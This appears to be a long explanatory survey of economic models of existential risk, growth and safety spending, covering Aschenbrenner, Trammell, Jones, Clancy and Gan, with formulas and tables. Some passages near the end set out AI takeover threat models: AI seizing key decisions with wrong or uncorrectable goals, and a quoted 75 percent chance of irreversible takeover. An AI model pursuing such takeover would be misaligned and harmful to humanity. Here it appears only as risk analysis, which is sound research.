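In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one commenter explains that speeding through the dangerous period raises risk at first but lowers the total chance of catastrophe, because the area under the hazard curve is smaller. The reply is that this argument probably fails if the peak is high enough, as it might be with artificial general intelligence, and if society is still at a low level of risk.

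A high peak alone doesn't reverse the result for state risk. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year today, but the technology ahead raises it to 5 percent a year for 40 years, after which the danger ends. Crossing this period adds 2 to cumulative risk and leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. Crossing it twice as fast leaves a 37 percent chance, so speed matters more when the peak is high.

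The objection is stronger as an argument for delay. Waiting 1,000 years at today's hazard rate adds only 0.1 to cumulative risk, so waiting is far safer than crossing if only those 1,000 years count. Over the whole future, delay alone lowers the chance of survival from 14 to 12 percent, because the crossing is just as dangerous afterward. But the delay would be worthwhile if people used the time to make the crossing more than 5 percent less dangerous.

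The same critic, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests flattening the curve instead, by spending more on safety while growth continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree. They say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, and they favor well-targeted safety measures that do little to hinder broad technological progress.

### Safety work that needs time

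The result for state risk assumes that protection depends on technology, wealth and policy, all of which arrive sooner when progress speeds up. Some protection may instead depend on how much time passes, because institutions have to learn from experience and some research can't be hurried.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how this could reverse their conclusion. In their example the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the denominator represents protection that improves over time regardless of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and civilization has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk grows without bound and catastrophe is certain.

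Even a little learning of this kind would matter in their main simulation. Halting technology for one year today would add about 0.0011 to cumulative risk, compared with the 0.43 still to come. The halt would therefore reduce total risk if that year's safety work permanently lowered the hazard rate at every later technology level by more than about 0.25 percent. This applies only to work that people couldn't do just as well while technology advanced.

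Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the same comparison for AI. In that analysis, slowing development prolongs state risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged, so extra time helps only if safety research during that time reduces the risk. Safety research can also become more productive as the technology improves, which weakens the case for halting early. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard rate.

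## Directing research toward safety: Jones 2016 and Aschenbrenner 2020

In the previous models, safety spending reduces consumption and doesn't reduce research. But a biologist who spends a career on vaccines can't also spend it improving crops. If the planner also has to divide scientists between safety and other research, safety effort slows growth directly.

### Research that saves lives

Jones studied this choice for ordinary deaths in the richer model of *Life and Growth*. Everyone in that economy has one of four jobs. Workers make either consumption goods or lifesaving goods, and scientists look for ideas that make one of these two groups more productive. A person's risk of death depends only on the supply of lifesaving goods per person, so consumption does not raise it.

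New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more scientists and therefore a growing population. If the population grows at a rate n and the division of jobs stays fixed, output per person in both sectors eventually grows at

g = r · n.

Here r is the percentage gain in output per worker that eventually follows from a 1 percent rise in the number of scientists.

The share of workers who make consumption goods is x. For a given stock of ideas and number of workers, it is also the share of potential consumption that people keep. The planner chooses x so that

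(1 − x)/x = η · m · V.

In this equation, m is the death rate, and η is the percentage by which it falls when lifesaving output rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

As the economy grows, the rising value of life, V, strengthens the case for lifesaving work, while the falling death rate, m, weakens it. Once people are rich, each 1 percent rise in consumption raises V by about γ − 1 percent. Each 1 percent rise in lifesaving output lowers m by η percent, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. If γ is above 1 + η, V rises faster than m falls, and the planner keeps moving people into lifesaving work. If γ is below 1 + η, the lifesaving sector's share shrinks toward zero.

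The table shows the long-run result for a hypothetical economy with η = 0.3, r = 1 and population growth of 1 percent a year. If the division of jobs stayed fixed, consumption per person would grow by 1 percent a year.

| γ | Optimal growth of consumption per person | Yearly change in consumption's share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1% | approaches zero, as the share nears 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | −0.1% |
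| 2 | 0.53% | −0.23% |
| 3 | 0.32% | −0.34% |

Moving people to lifesaving work slows consumption growth because fewer workers make consumption goods and fewer scientists improve them. At γ = 2, the planner gives up almost half of the economy's potential growth. Unlike in Jones's Russian roulette model, however, growth never stops. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, stresses that growth in the richer model isn't harmful and only competes with safety for innovators.

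Clancy calls the shift a "pivot to safety" and thinks rich countries have been making it for decades. Jones found that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and the increase seems to reflect more health care as well as higher prices. Clancy also points to the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules, which has risen sharply since 1970, and to the growth of research on alternative energy. He describes the evidence as correlational. Most of it concerns dangers that kill people one at a time or damage the environment, so it provides little evidence about whether societies will also pay to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

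### When consumption is also dangerous

Aschenbrenner adapted Jones's model to existential risk in a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which became a working paper in 2020. The four jobs are the same, but the second sector now makes safety goods, such as laboratory protection or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^μ · H^(−η),

where C is the total output of consumption goods and H is the total output of safety goods. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by μ percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by η percent. (Aschenbrenner writes ε and β for these exponents.)

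The hazard rate depends on totals because the risk of nuclear winter, for example, depends on the number of weapons, regardless of population. Utility still depends on consumption per person, c.

The planner now has two reasons to move workers out of consumption, since doing so makes more safety goods and fewer dangerous ones. The rule becomes

(1 − x)/x = η · δ · V / (1 − μ · δ · V),

where V = v/(u′(c) · c) is the value of the future in years of consumption. The term μδV is the part of the benefit from extra consumption that the extra danger cancels.

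In Aschenbrenner's calibration, μ is 0.4, η is 0.3 and the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year. A year of life is worth four years of consumption and the discount rate is 2 percent, so V is roughly 200. Danger then offsets about 8 percent of the benefit of consumption, and the rule assigns about 6 percent of workers to safety, close to Aschenbrenner's target of 5 percent.

The planner in this model always puts some effort into safety, because the hazard rate would be infinite if nobody made safety goods. The planner can come very close to full effort but never reaches it.

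### How danger grows with the size of the economy

Suppose the division of jobs never changes. Consumption and safety output then both grow at n + g, and the hazard rate grows at

(μ − η) · (n + g).

If μ is below η, the hazard rate falls as the economy grows, and civilization can survive even if people never value safety more than they do now. If μ is above η, the hazard rate rises without limit. With the calibrated exponents, r = 1 and n = 1 percent, it rises by 0.2 percent a year.

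An optimizing planner can do better by moving people to safety. When μ is above η and γ is above 1, μδV approaches 1 in the long run, so danger cancels almost the whole benefit of extra consumption. The planner won't let μδV exceed 1, because extra consumption would then do more harm than good. The hazard rate therefore has to fall as fast as V rises, which is γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person. Combining this with the hazard function gives that growth rate:

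(η · (n + g) − μ · n) / (γ + μ − 1).

With r = 1, n = 1 percent and γ = 1.5, consumption per person eventually grows by about 0.22 percent a year, although 1 percent is feasible. The hazard rate falls by 0.11 percent a year, so it takes more than 600 years to halve. The shares of workers and scientists in the consumption sector each halve about every 180 years, so nearly everyone ends up working on safety.

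The formula also implies that consumption per person can grow only if μ is below (1 + r) · η. Above that level, the hazard rate would rise even if society froze consumption per person and put almost everyone into safety, because population growth would keep raising total consumption by more than safety output could offset.

| Size of μ | Fixed division of jobs | Optimal division, γ at most 1 | Optimal division, γ above 1 |
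|---|---|---|---|
| Below η | Survival possible | Survival possible; safety's share approaches zero | Survival possible; safety's share approaches 100% if γ is above 1 + (η − μ)(1 + 1/r), and zero if γ is below it |
| Between η and (1 + r)η | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible; safety's share approaches 100% |
| Above (1 + r)η | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

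In the middle row, a planner with γ at or below 1 also moves people to safety, but too slowly. (The 2019 draft reverses two signs in its formula for the value of the future. This affects how the hazard rate behaves when γ is below 1, but catastrophe is still certain.)

In the bottom row, stopping population growth doesn't help for long because it also ends the growth of safety technology, so the hazard rate stays constant until the catastrophe happens. This result depends on where growth comes from. If productivity rose by itself with a constant population, society could freeze consumption and let safety output grow. That would lower the hazard rate for any μ, so the case in the bottom row would not arise.

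### Which case applies

Aschenbrenner thinks μ probably exceeds η. Over the past century, output and technological danger both seem to have grown many times over, while the share of output spent on safety doesn't seem to have fallen. Under the hazard function, this can happen only if μ exceeds η. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody can observe the hazard rate.

His account of the past also fits the function badly. He says that a century or two ago, people made almost no effort to reduce existential risk and the danger was low, but in the calibrated function, very low safety output means high danger. For example, if the world once produced a thirtieth of today's consumption and a thousandth of today's safety goods, the function gives a hazard rate about twice as high as today's. The function doesn't allow for an economy that needs no protection because it has no dangerous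 technology, so past risk levels are poor evidence for its exponents.

For r, Aschenbrenner takes a range of 1/2 to 2 from earlier work by Jones and Paul Romer, and he thinks the low end fits better with more recent evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. At r = 1/2, catastrophe is certain if μ is more than one and a half times η. He finds this case surprisingly plausible. The calibration narrowly avoids it, but lowering η from 0.3 to 0.26 would make survival impossible.

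However, the certainty applies to an infinite future. With η = 0.26 and maximum safety effort, the hazard rate would rise by only about 0.01 percent a year, and nobody would notice the increase for thousands of years.

Aschenbrenner sets aside the case where catastrophe is certain because no policy could then secure a long future. People who care about that future may as well act as if catastrophe isn't inevitable. The argument is weaker for anyone who also cares whether civilization lasts another 500 years or another 5,000.

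### The simulated path

Aschenbrenner simulates the middle case with γ = 1.5, ρ = 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent a year. At first nearly everyone works in consumption, and growth speeds up. As people get richer, the planner moves workers into safety, and later moves scientists there too. Consumption growth then slows while safety output grows faster.

The hazard rate rises for centuries, peaks well after the present day and then declines toward zero. A civilization that has survived until today has about a 19 percent chance of surviving forever, compared with 65 percent in the later state-risk simulation, although both start from a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent. Aschenbrenner describes the exercise as an illustration and notes that a different hazard rate today would rescale the whole curve. The abstract of his 2020 working paper reports the same rise and fall for "moderate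 parameters".

Such a slow curve is hard to test because an observer would see only rising danger over the few hundred years around the present, which would also be true if the hazard rate never fell.

### Speeding up both kinds of research

To study faster growth, Aschenbrenner doubles population growth to 2 percent for 30 years, which adds scientists and workers to both sectors. The hazard rate rises faster at first, and even an observer hundreds of years later would conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also get rich sooner and so shift toward safety sooner. The chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, so cumulative risk falls by about 0.075, equal to the risk from 75 years at today's hazard rate.

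When Aschenbrenner instead simulates 40 years of 2 percent population growth followed by 40 years of no population growth, the economy returns to its old path and the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a recovery raises the chance of survival.

He also compares growth with patience. At γ = 1.5, doubling consumption per person raises the value of the future, V, about as much as cutting the discount rate from 2 to 1.41 percent. The equivalent cut is to 1.87 percent at γ = 1.1 and to 0.25 percent at γ = 4. These figures measure only how much people would want safety, so they overstate how well growth reduces risk.

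### Objections to the hazard function

Much of this depends on μ and η staying constant forever. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful later, for example if advanced AI became very good at detecting new pathogens. An economist who measured the exponents now could then wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. People could also switch from dangerous goods to safer ones, which would lower μ without anyone consuming less. Aschenbrenner's planner can't do this, because all consumption goods in the model are equally dangerous.

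Another objection is that danger comes from doing new things, but the function counts only how much people produce. A defender could reply that rapid expansion is safe if enough of it goes to protection. Suppose AI developers spend 5 percent of their budget on safety, then increase the budget tenfold and put four-fifths of the new money into safety. With the calibrated exponents, the hazard rate falls to about a third of its old level. That is reassuring if the extra checks are in place before anyone runs the new systems, but if the first run of a new system is the dangerous event, as in Jones's roulette model, safety spending after that run cannot prevent the harm.

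Aschenbrenner also assumes that both kinds of research have the same returns, because he sees no reason to think they differ. They may well differ for AI, since adding people and computers might speed up work on capabilities more easily than work on safety, which may need a few researchers to solve problems in sequence. If so, growth with a fixed division of jobs is more dangerous than the model implies. Whether maximum effort can contain the danger depends only on the returns to safety research, which must be above one-third when μ = 0.4 and η = 0.3.

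Safety also doesn't improve by itself in the model, so slower growth never lets protection catch up. If protection improved by 0.1 percent a year even without growth, stagnation would no longer make catastrophe certain. Starting from today's level, the hazard rate would add up to 1 over all future years, which would give civilization a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. A growing economy would benefit from the same improvement, so this doesn't settle which path is safer, but it removes the strongest argument against stopping growth.

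A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* endorses Carl Shulman's objection that no single body makes this decision for the world, which Shulman considers the main difficulty. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in his draft that real societies probably won't divide resources optimally, because everyone benefits from safety whether or not they pay for it. He treats the planner's choice as the best that an impatient public would support.

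### Replacing safety research with a consumption share

Trammell and Aschenbrenner removed the safety sector in their 2024 version, so the planner chooses only the consumption share. This makes the model much simpler, and its results no longer depend on population growth driving the economy. Technology can also raise the hazard rate directly, whereas in the 2019 hazard function a new consumption idea adds no danger until people use it to produce more.

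The simpler model can't show how much growth a society should give up for safety research, or what happens when one kind of research speeds up and the other doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still think it matters which kind speeds up. They write that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

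### Whether anyone can steer science

Both models with directed research assume that people can tell in advance which ideas will make life safer. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted this in 1955. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years at most. Clancy replies that a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

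Clancy himself analyzes policies that speed up science in general, such as better ways of awarding grants. He considers the danger that advances in biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, the yearly risk jumps after a certain date, and faster science brings forward both that date and the benefits of research.

Clancy estimates that, without that danger, a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If engineered pandemics can kill many people but can't end civilization, faster science is still worthwhile as long as they add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality. He takes his forecasts of the danger from a tournament with 170 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters (people with a good record in short-term forecasting). Both groups' forecasts are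 well below that limit.

The risk of extinction could make faster science harmful on balance, depending on whose forecasts are right. The yearly extinction risk that Clancy derives from the experts' forecasts is 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of his model, using the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figure, which Clancy leans toward.

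Clancy also describes a case in which slowing biology would help. AI companies might develop defenses against engineered viruses on a schedule that academic science doesn't affect. Faster biology would then give terrorists new weapons before the defenses were ready. But if the defenses have to come from biology, slowing it delays them too, and Clancy sees some evidence that science could eventually reduce the danger.

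## How much to spend: Jones's 2025 calculation for AI

Models that run over centuries can show whether safety spending should rise or fall, but they are little help in deciding how much to spend this year. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) tries to estimate how much Americans should pay to make AI less likely to kill everyone. It assumes that companies will develop dangerous AI at a given pace, whereas "The A.I. Dilemma" considered whether to develop it at all.

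### Pricing a 1 percent risk

US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, which implies that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. US output is about $86,000 a person a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output. If the danger arrives at some point in the next 20 years, this amount spread over those years comes to about 5 percent of output a year.

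That figure is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost about 4 percent of GDP. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In an earlier model with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

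The Covid-19 loss was 4 percent of roughly one year's output. In proportion, a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's output, or 0.7 percent a year for 20 years. That is still a lot of money, but well below 4 percent every year.

### From spending to risk

People consume C = A · x, as in the earlier models, and the rest of their income goes to safety. The danger is a single event at the end of a period of T years. Its probability, P, depends on how much society has spent by then:

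P = P₀ · (1 − φ + φ · e^(−k(1−x))), with k = −T · log(1 − ξ).

P₀ is the risk without any safety effort, and φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove. The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of this removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's output on safety.

In the baseline, P₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending a full year's output would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 percent.

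The planner also needs V, the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, who will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Adjusting for the shorter remaining life and discounting at 1 percent a year lowers V to about 122.

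At the optimum, the marginal cost of safety spending equals its marginal benefit:

x^(−γ) = k · φ · P₀ · e^(−k(1−x)) · V.

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption, which rises as people give up more. The right side is the value of the risk that a little more spending would remove, and it falls as spending grows. If the right side is below 1 when x = 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending and the no-effort limit binds. Jones simplifies this condition to

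ξ · T · (φ · P₀ · V) < 1,

where the term in brackets is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline this is about 0.6 years of output, so the left side is 3 and the planner spends. If ξ or φ were a fifth as large, or P₀ a tenth as large, the planner would spend nothing.

### Jones's results

With γ = 2, the baseline planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

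| Scenario | Safety spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
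| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some value on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective safety work can raise or lower optimal spending. As effectiveness, ξ, rises from 20 to 50 percent, spending more than doubles, but at 80 percent the planner spends less because almost no removable risk is left.

Every row except the last counts only people alive today. The last row adds an equal number of future people and values each of their lives at twice the remaining lifetime value of an average American alive now. This triples V and almost doubles spending. Longtermists would count far more future people, but Jones's case doesn't depend on counting them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.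 They add that a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument, because acting on it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

Since nobody knows the true parameters, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years.

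| Simulations | Average spending, % of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.1 | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value on future generations | 18.4 | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Selfish, with risks of up to 10% | 20.7 | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the runs with no spending, the risk is small and safety work is ineffective. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He says he can't give the exact number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

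### Ten years of costs

These results seem to contain a mismatch of units. V is measured in years of consumption, but the planner gives up a share of consumption in each of T years, so the cost should be T times as large as the formula implies. With V = 122, the formula as printed gives exactly Jones's 15.8 percent, so the missing factor of T affects his results.

Measured in dollars, too, the spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. In the baseline, spending a year's consumption on mitigation costs $56,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The recommended plan gives up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years, or about $88,000 a person, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

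If the cost is multiplied by T, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline brings only 42 cents of benefit, so the planner spends nothing. Spending also falls to zero in every other row of the first table except the one where the planner values future generations, where it falls to 2.7 percent. Optimal spending would also be zero in most of the selfish simulations with risks of up to 2 percent, probably more than four-fifths of them.

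Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher, or safety work more effective, than Jones assumes. With his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the planner would spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at 10 percent, the planner would again spend 15.8 percent.

Risks of that size aren't unusual in surveys. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although they weren't asked specifically about the next decade. Lashkari (2023) is wary of such surveys in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (misdated slides, since they discuss the 2025 paper). He lists overconfidence and question framing as possible biases, and quotes critics who think people already worried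 about extinction shaped the survey.

Jones's opening arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because it spreads the $100,000 over 20 years. But it doesn't account for how effective the spending would be, so Jones calls it "incomplete so far" in his August 2025 slides.

### How much risk a dollar removes

Before his full calibration, Jones makes a rougher estimate. He supposes that spending 1 percent more on safety lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level. Multiplying this elasticity of 0.01 by a 1 percent risk and a V of 180 gives safety spending of 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over ten years, that would be 0.18 percent of GDP, or roughly $56 billion, a year.

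Lashkari questions the 0.01. He calculates that it justifies spending about $1,000 per person, whereas spending in the baseline calibration is 16 percent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000 per person, every year. The elasticity at the baseline optimum is 0.275, more than 27 times as large as 0.01, and Jones has no evidence for either number.

A commenter in the forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raises the same question about Jones's paper, asking how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and adds that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of having increased it. Jones's function excludes the possibility that safety spending increases risk, because more spending never raises P. If some safety work also speeds up dangerous development, φ and ξ could be negative for that part of the budget.

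Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade would lower the risk of catastrophe from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about 5.4 percent of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from these estimates that β, the elasticity of the risk with respect to x, is above 86.7, a much more hopeful figure.

To get this number, $40 billion a year has to be about 0.064 percent of potential consumption, so the total must be around $62 trillion, which is roughly what households spend worldwide. Then

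β = log(1.85/1.75) / 0.00064 ≈ 87.

If the US paid alone, $40 billion would be about 0.13 percent of its output and β would be about 43. If the program removed only 0.01 percentage points of risk, β would be about 8. Nobody has observed such a reduction, so the estimate depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgment.

Even if that judgment is right, the figure describes only the first dollars spent. Giving up all consumption can't remove more than 100 percent of the risk, so if the first 0.064 percent removes 5.4 percent, later spending must on average achieve far less per dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner correctly use the estimate to support diminishing returns (β above 1), but it can't also serve as the β that holds all the way down to x = 0, or as the one in their threshold for the speed of development. The next table shows what extending it that far would imply.

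| Share of consumption given up for ten years | Risk removed if β stays at 86.7 | Risk removed in Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 58% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 99% | 15% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 25% |

It's hard to believe that spending 10 percent of consumption on safety would make the world ten thousand times safer. Some dangers would remain because nobody would know how to prevent them, and people with the right skills can't be trained quickly, however much is spent.

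The first row matters more for policy today. Counting only American lives, Shulman and Thornley's program would save about 340,000 lives in expectation, at around $1.2 million each, far below the official $10 million. In Jones's baseline, the first dollars spent save lives at about $16 million each, which is above the official figure. So the case for a program of tens of billions of dollars a year depends mostly on whether projects as cost-effective as Shulman and Thornley's exist, and some probably do while so little is being spent. The case for spending 8 or 16 percent of GDP requires such projects to remain available at roughly 60 to 125 times the scale, and neither paper shows that they would.

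### Whether people value extinction this way

Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that people's willingness to pay for car or airplane safety carries over to AI, because much of that spending protects the people who pay for it. Similarly, people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly lowered their own risk.

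Asteroid defense is a closer comparison. Chevalier estimates that US efforts since 2015 have halved the risk of an impact that destroys the country or a large part of it. Over ten years, this lowers the probability by about 0.0012 percentage points, which saves around 4,000 lives in expectation. At a generous estimate of $3 billion in total spending, the US has paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved. The corresponding figure in Jones's calibration is $7.5 million.

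This may show that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they don't understand very small probabilities. The first explanation seems weaker, because only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense. Chevalier's calculation also assumes that each dollar buys the same amount of protection. If the US bought the cheapest protection first, saving one more life might have cost much more than $0.75 million.

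Lashkari suggests US spending on climate change mitigation and prevention as another benchmark, at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. He also notes that economists often treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. A cautious planner who prepares for the worst plausible case would still have no clear answer on how much to spend, because the worst case for the danger justifies more spending and the worst case for the effectiveness of mitigation justifies none.

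### Curvature and tolerance for risk

The curvature of utility, γ, has little effect on optimal spending in Jones's 2025 calculation. With his formula as printed, spending is about 19 percent of GDP at γ = 0.5 and 14 percent at γ = 3. Jones fixes the value of life at its observed level, so γ affects only how much utility people lose by giving up consumption.

Curvature matters much more in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, where the planner also weighs the benefits of AI. When utility has a ceiling, the planner accepts little extinction risk in exchange for faster growth and would pay a lot to remove that risk. If no amount of spending can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people). When utility has no ceiling, the planner accepts much higher risks, as in Jones's earlier models.

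But Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner of the second kind would pay a great deal for safety. Jones's earlier AI model shows why. Under logarithmic utility, its planner accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. To remove that risk, the planner would give up as much as 96 percent of the higher consumption. The planner with γ = 2, who runs the AI briefly and faces a 4 percent risk, would give up about 31 percent. People who would take the gamble may have more reason to pay for safety than people who would refuse it, because they expect more from the future.

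Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety and alignment (making an AI's goals compatible with human flourishing). Their account of how AI might cause extinction also makes effective spending look harder than it does in Jones's model. It has four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over key decisions (p₂), and its goals are either wrong from the start (p₃) or initially right but impossible to correct when they later go wrong (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

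p₁ · p₂ · (p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄).

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total risk is 19 percent. Safety research that cuts p₃ to 40 percent lowers the total by 1.25 percentage points. If p₄ is instead 90 percent, the same research lowers it by only 0.25 points, since most of the AIs that start with good goals go wrong later. Jones's planner spends on safety for ten years, after which the planner is either dead or no longer at risk. If the danger can appear later, the spending may have to continue beyond ten years.

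Lashkari's slides also cast doubt on the usual values of γ. Studies estimate that the elasticity of the value of life with respect to income is about 0.5 to 1. In these models, that elasticity equals γ plus a small term, about 0.17 for the US, so γ would be roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Growiec and Prettner's main result and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for survival both require γ above 1. Macroeconomic evidence supports values above 1, which conflicts with the value-of-life studies, but neither kind of evidence comes from societies much richer than today's.

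### When safety spending changes the pace

Jones holds the pace of AI fixed, but Lashkari doubts that anyone can separate safety spending from decisions about development. Most well-known proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. Jones's own slides list slowing down as a possible way to reduce the risk.

If slowing down counts as safety effort, T, the number of years until the danger arrives, is no longer fixed. In Jones's results, delaying the danger from 5 years away to 20 lowers yearly spending from 16.9 to 10.2 percent of GDP. Total spending still rises from about 0.8 to 2 years' output, and the remaining risk falls from 0.78 to 0.62 percent. We can't use the model to compare this gain with what people lose by waiting, because their income in the model doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

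## Full effort as a limit on pace: Gan's 2026 model of AI development

In most of the earlier models, safety spending works immediately and the full-effort limit never matters. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan studies an AI developer that can stop serving customers for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. That research takes time to produce protection, so even at full effort protection can grow only so fast, which limits how soon the developer can safely finish.

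In Gan's paper, a regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan asks whether anyone can keep both promises, rather than what pace of progress is best.

### Safety knowledge that accumulates

The developer divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. The share for customers and capability research combined is now x, and safety effort, 1 − x, is the share for safety research, so x = 0 still means full effort. The usual division is 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

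Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, Q, which lowers the hazard rate of every later model:

δ = δ₀ · e^(−Q).

Here δ₀ is what the hazard rate would be if nobody had done any safety research. It includes state risk and transition risk, with ζ = 1. Adding 0.69 to Q halves the hazard rate.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with β = 2, a society could immediately cut its hazard rate to 1/57 of its level by consuming only 13 percent of what it could, but the rate would rise again as soon as consumption returned to normal. In Gan's model, the same reduction takes more than a year of full effort and then lasts. The developer therefore has a reason to work on safety before the danger arrives.

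Jones's and Aschenbrenner's planners, by contrast, move resources into safety as people get richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which uses the same technology as Gan's main paper, attributes the difference to three assumptions: the danger ends when development does, lost services count the same at every date, and learning depends on the share of computing power in safety research, not the amount. The last assumption matters a lot because computing power grows eightfold over 18 months. If learning depended on the amount, devoting 5 percent of computing power to safety research would produce more learning at the end than at the start, and waiting would look better.

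### Where the numbers come from

Most of the model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. Its example runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. A government cap on risk might lower the chance to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe.

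The deadline comes from the same source. If American developers halted, their closest foreign rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows a 12-month delay, which brings total development time to 30 months.

Gan sets the productivity of safety research by working backward from the 40 percent figure. He assumes that the cap on risk does as much good as a one-year pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual level. The pause has to lower cumulative risk from 1.39 to 0.51, so each month of usual safety effort must add 0.086 to Q, which removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

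### The minimum development time

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state risk of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or slightly under a 5 percent chance. The final model therefore needs

2.82 · e^(−Q) ≤ 0.0492,

which gives

Q ≥ log(2.82/0.0492) = log 57.3 = 4.05.

This leaves out transition risk, because the developer could make that as small as it liked by taking the last steps slowly.

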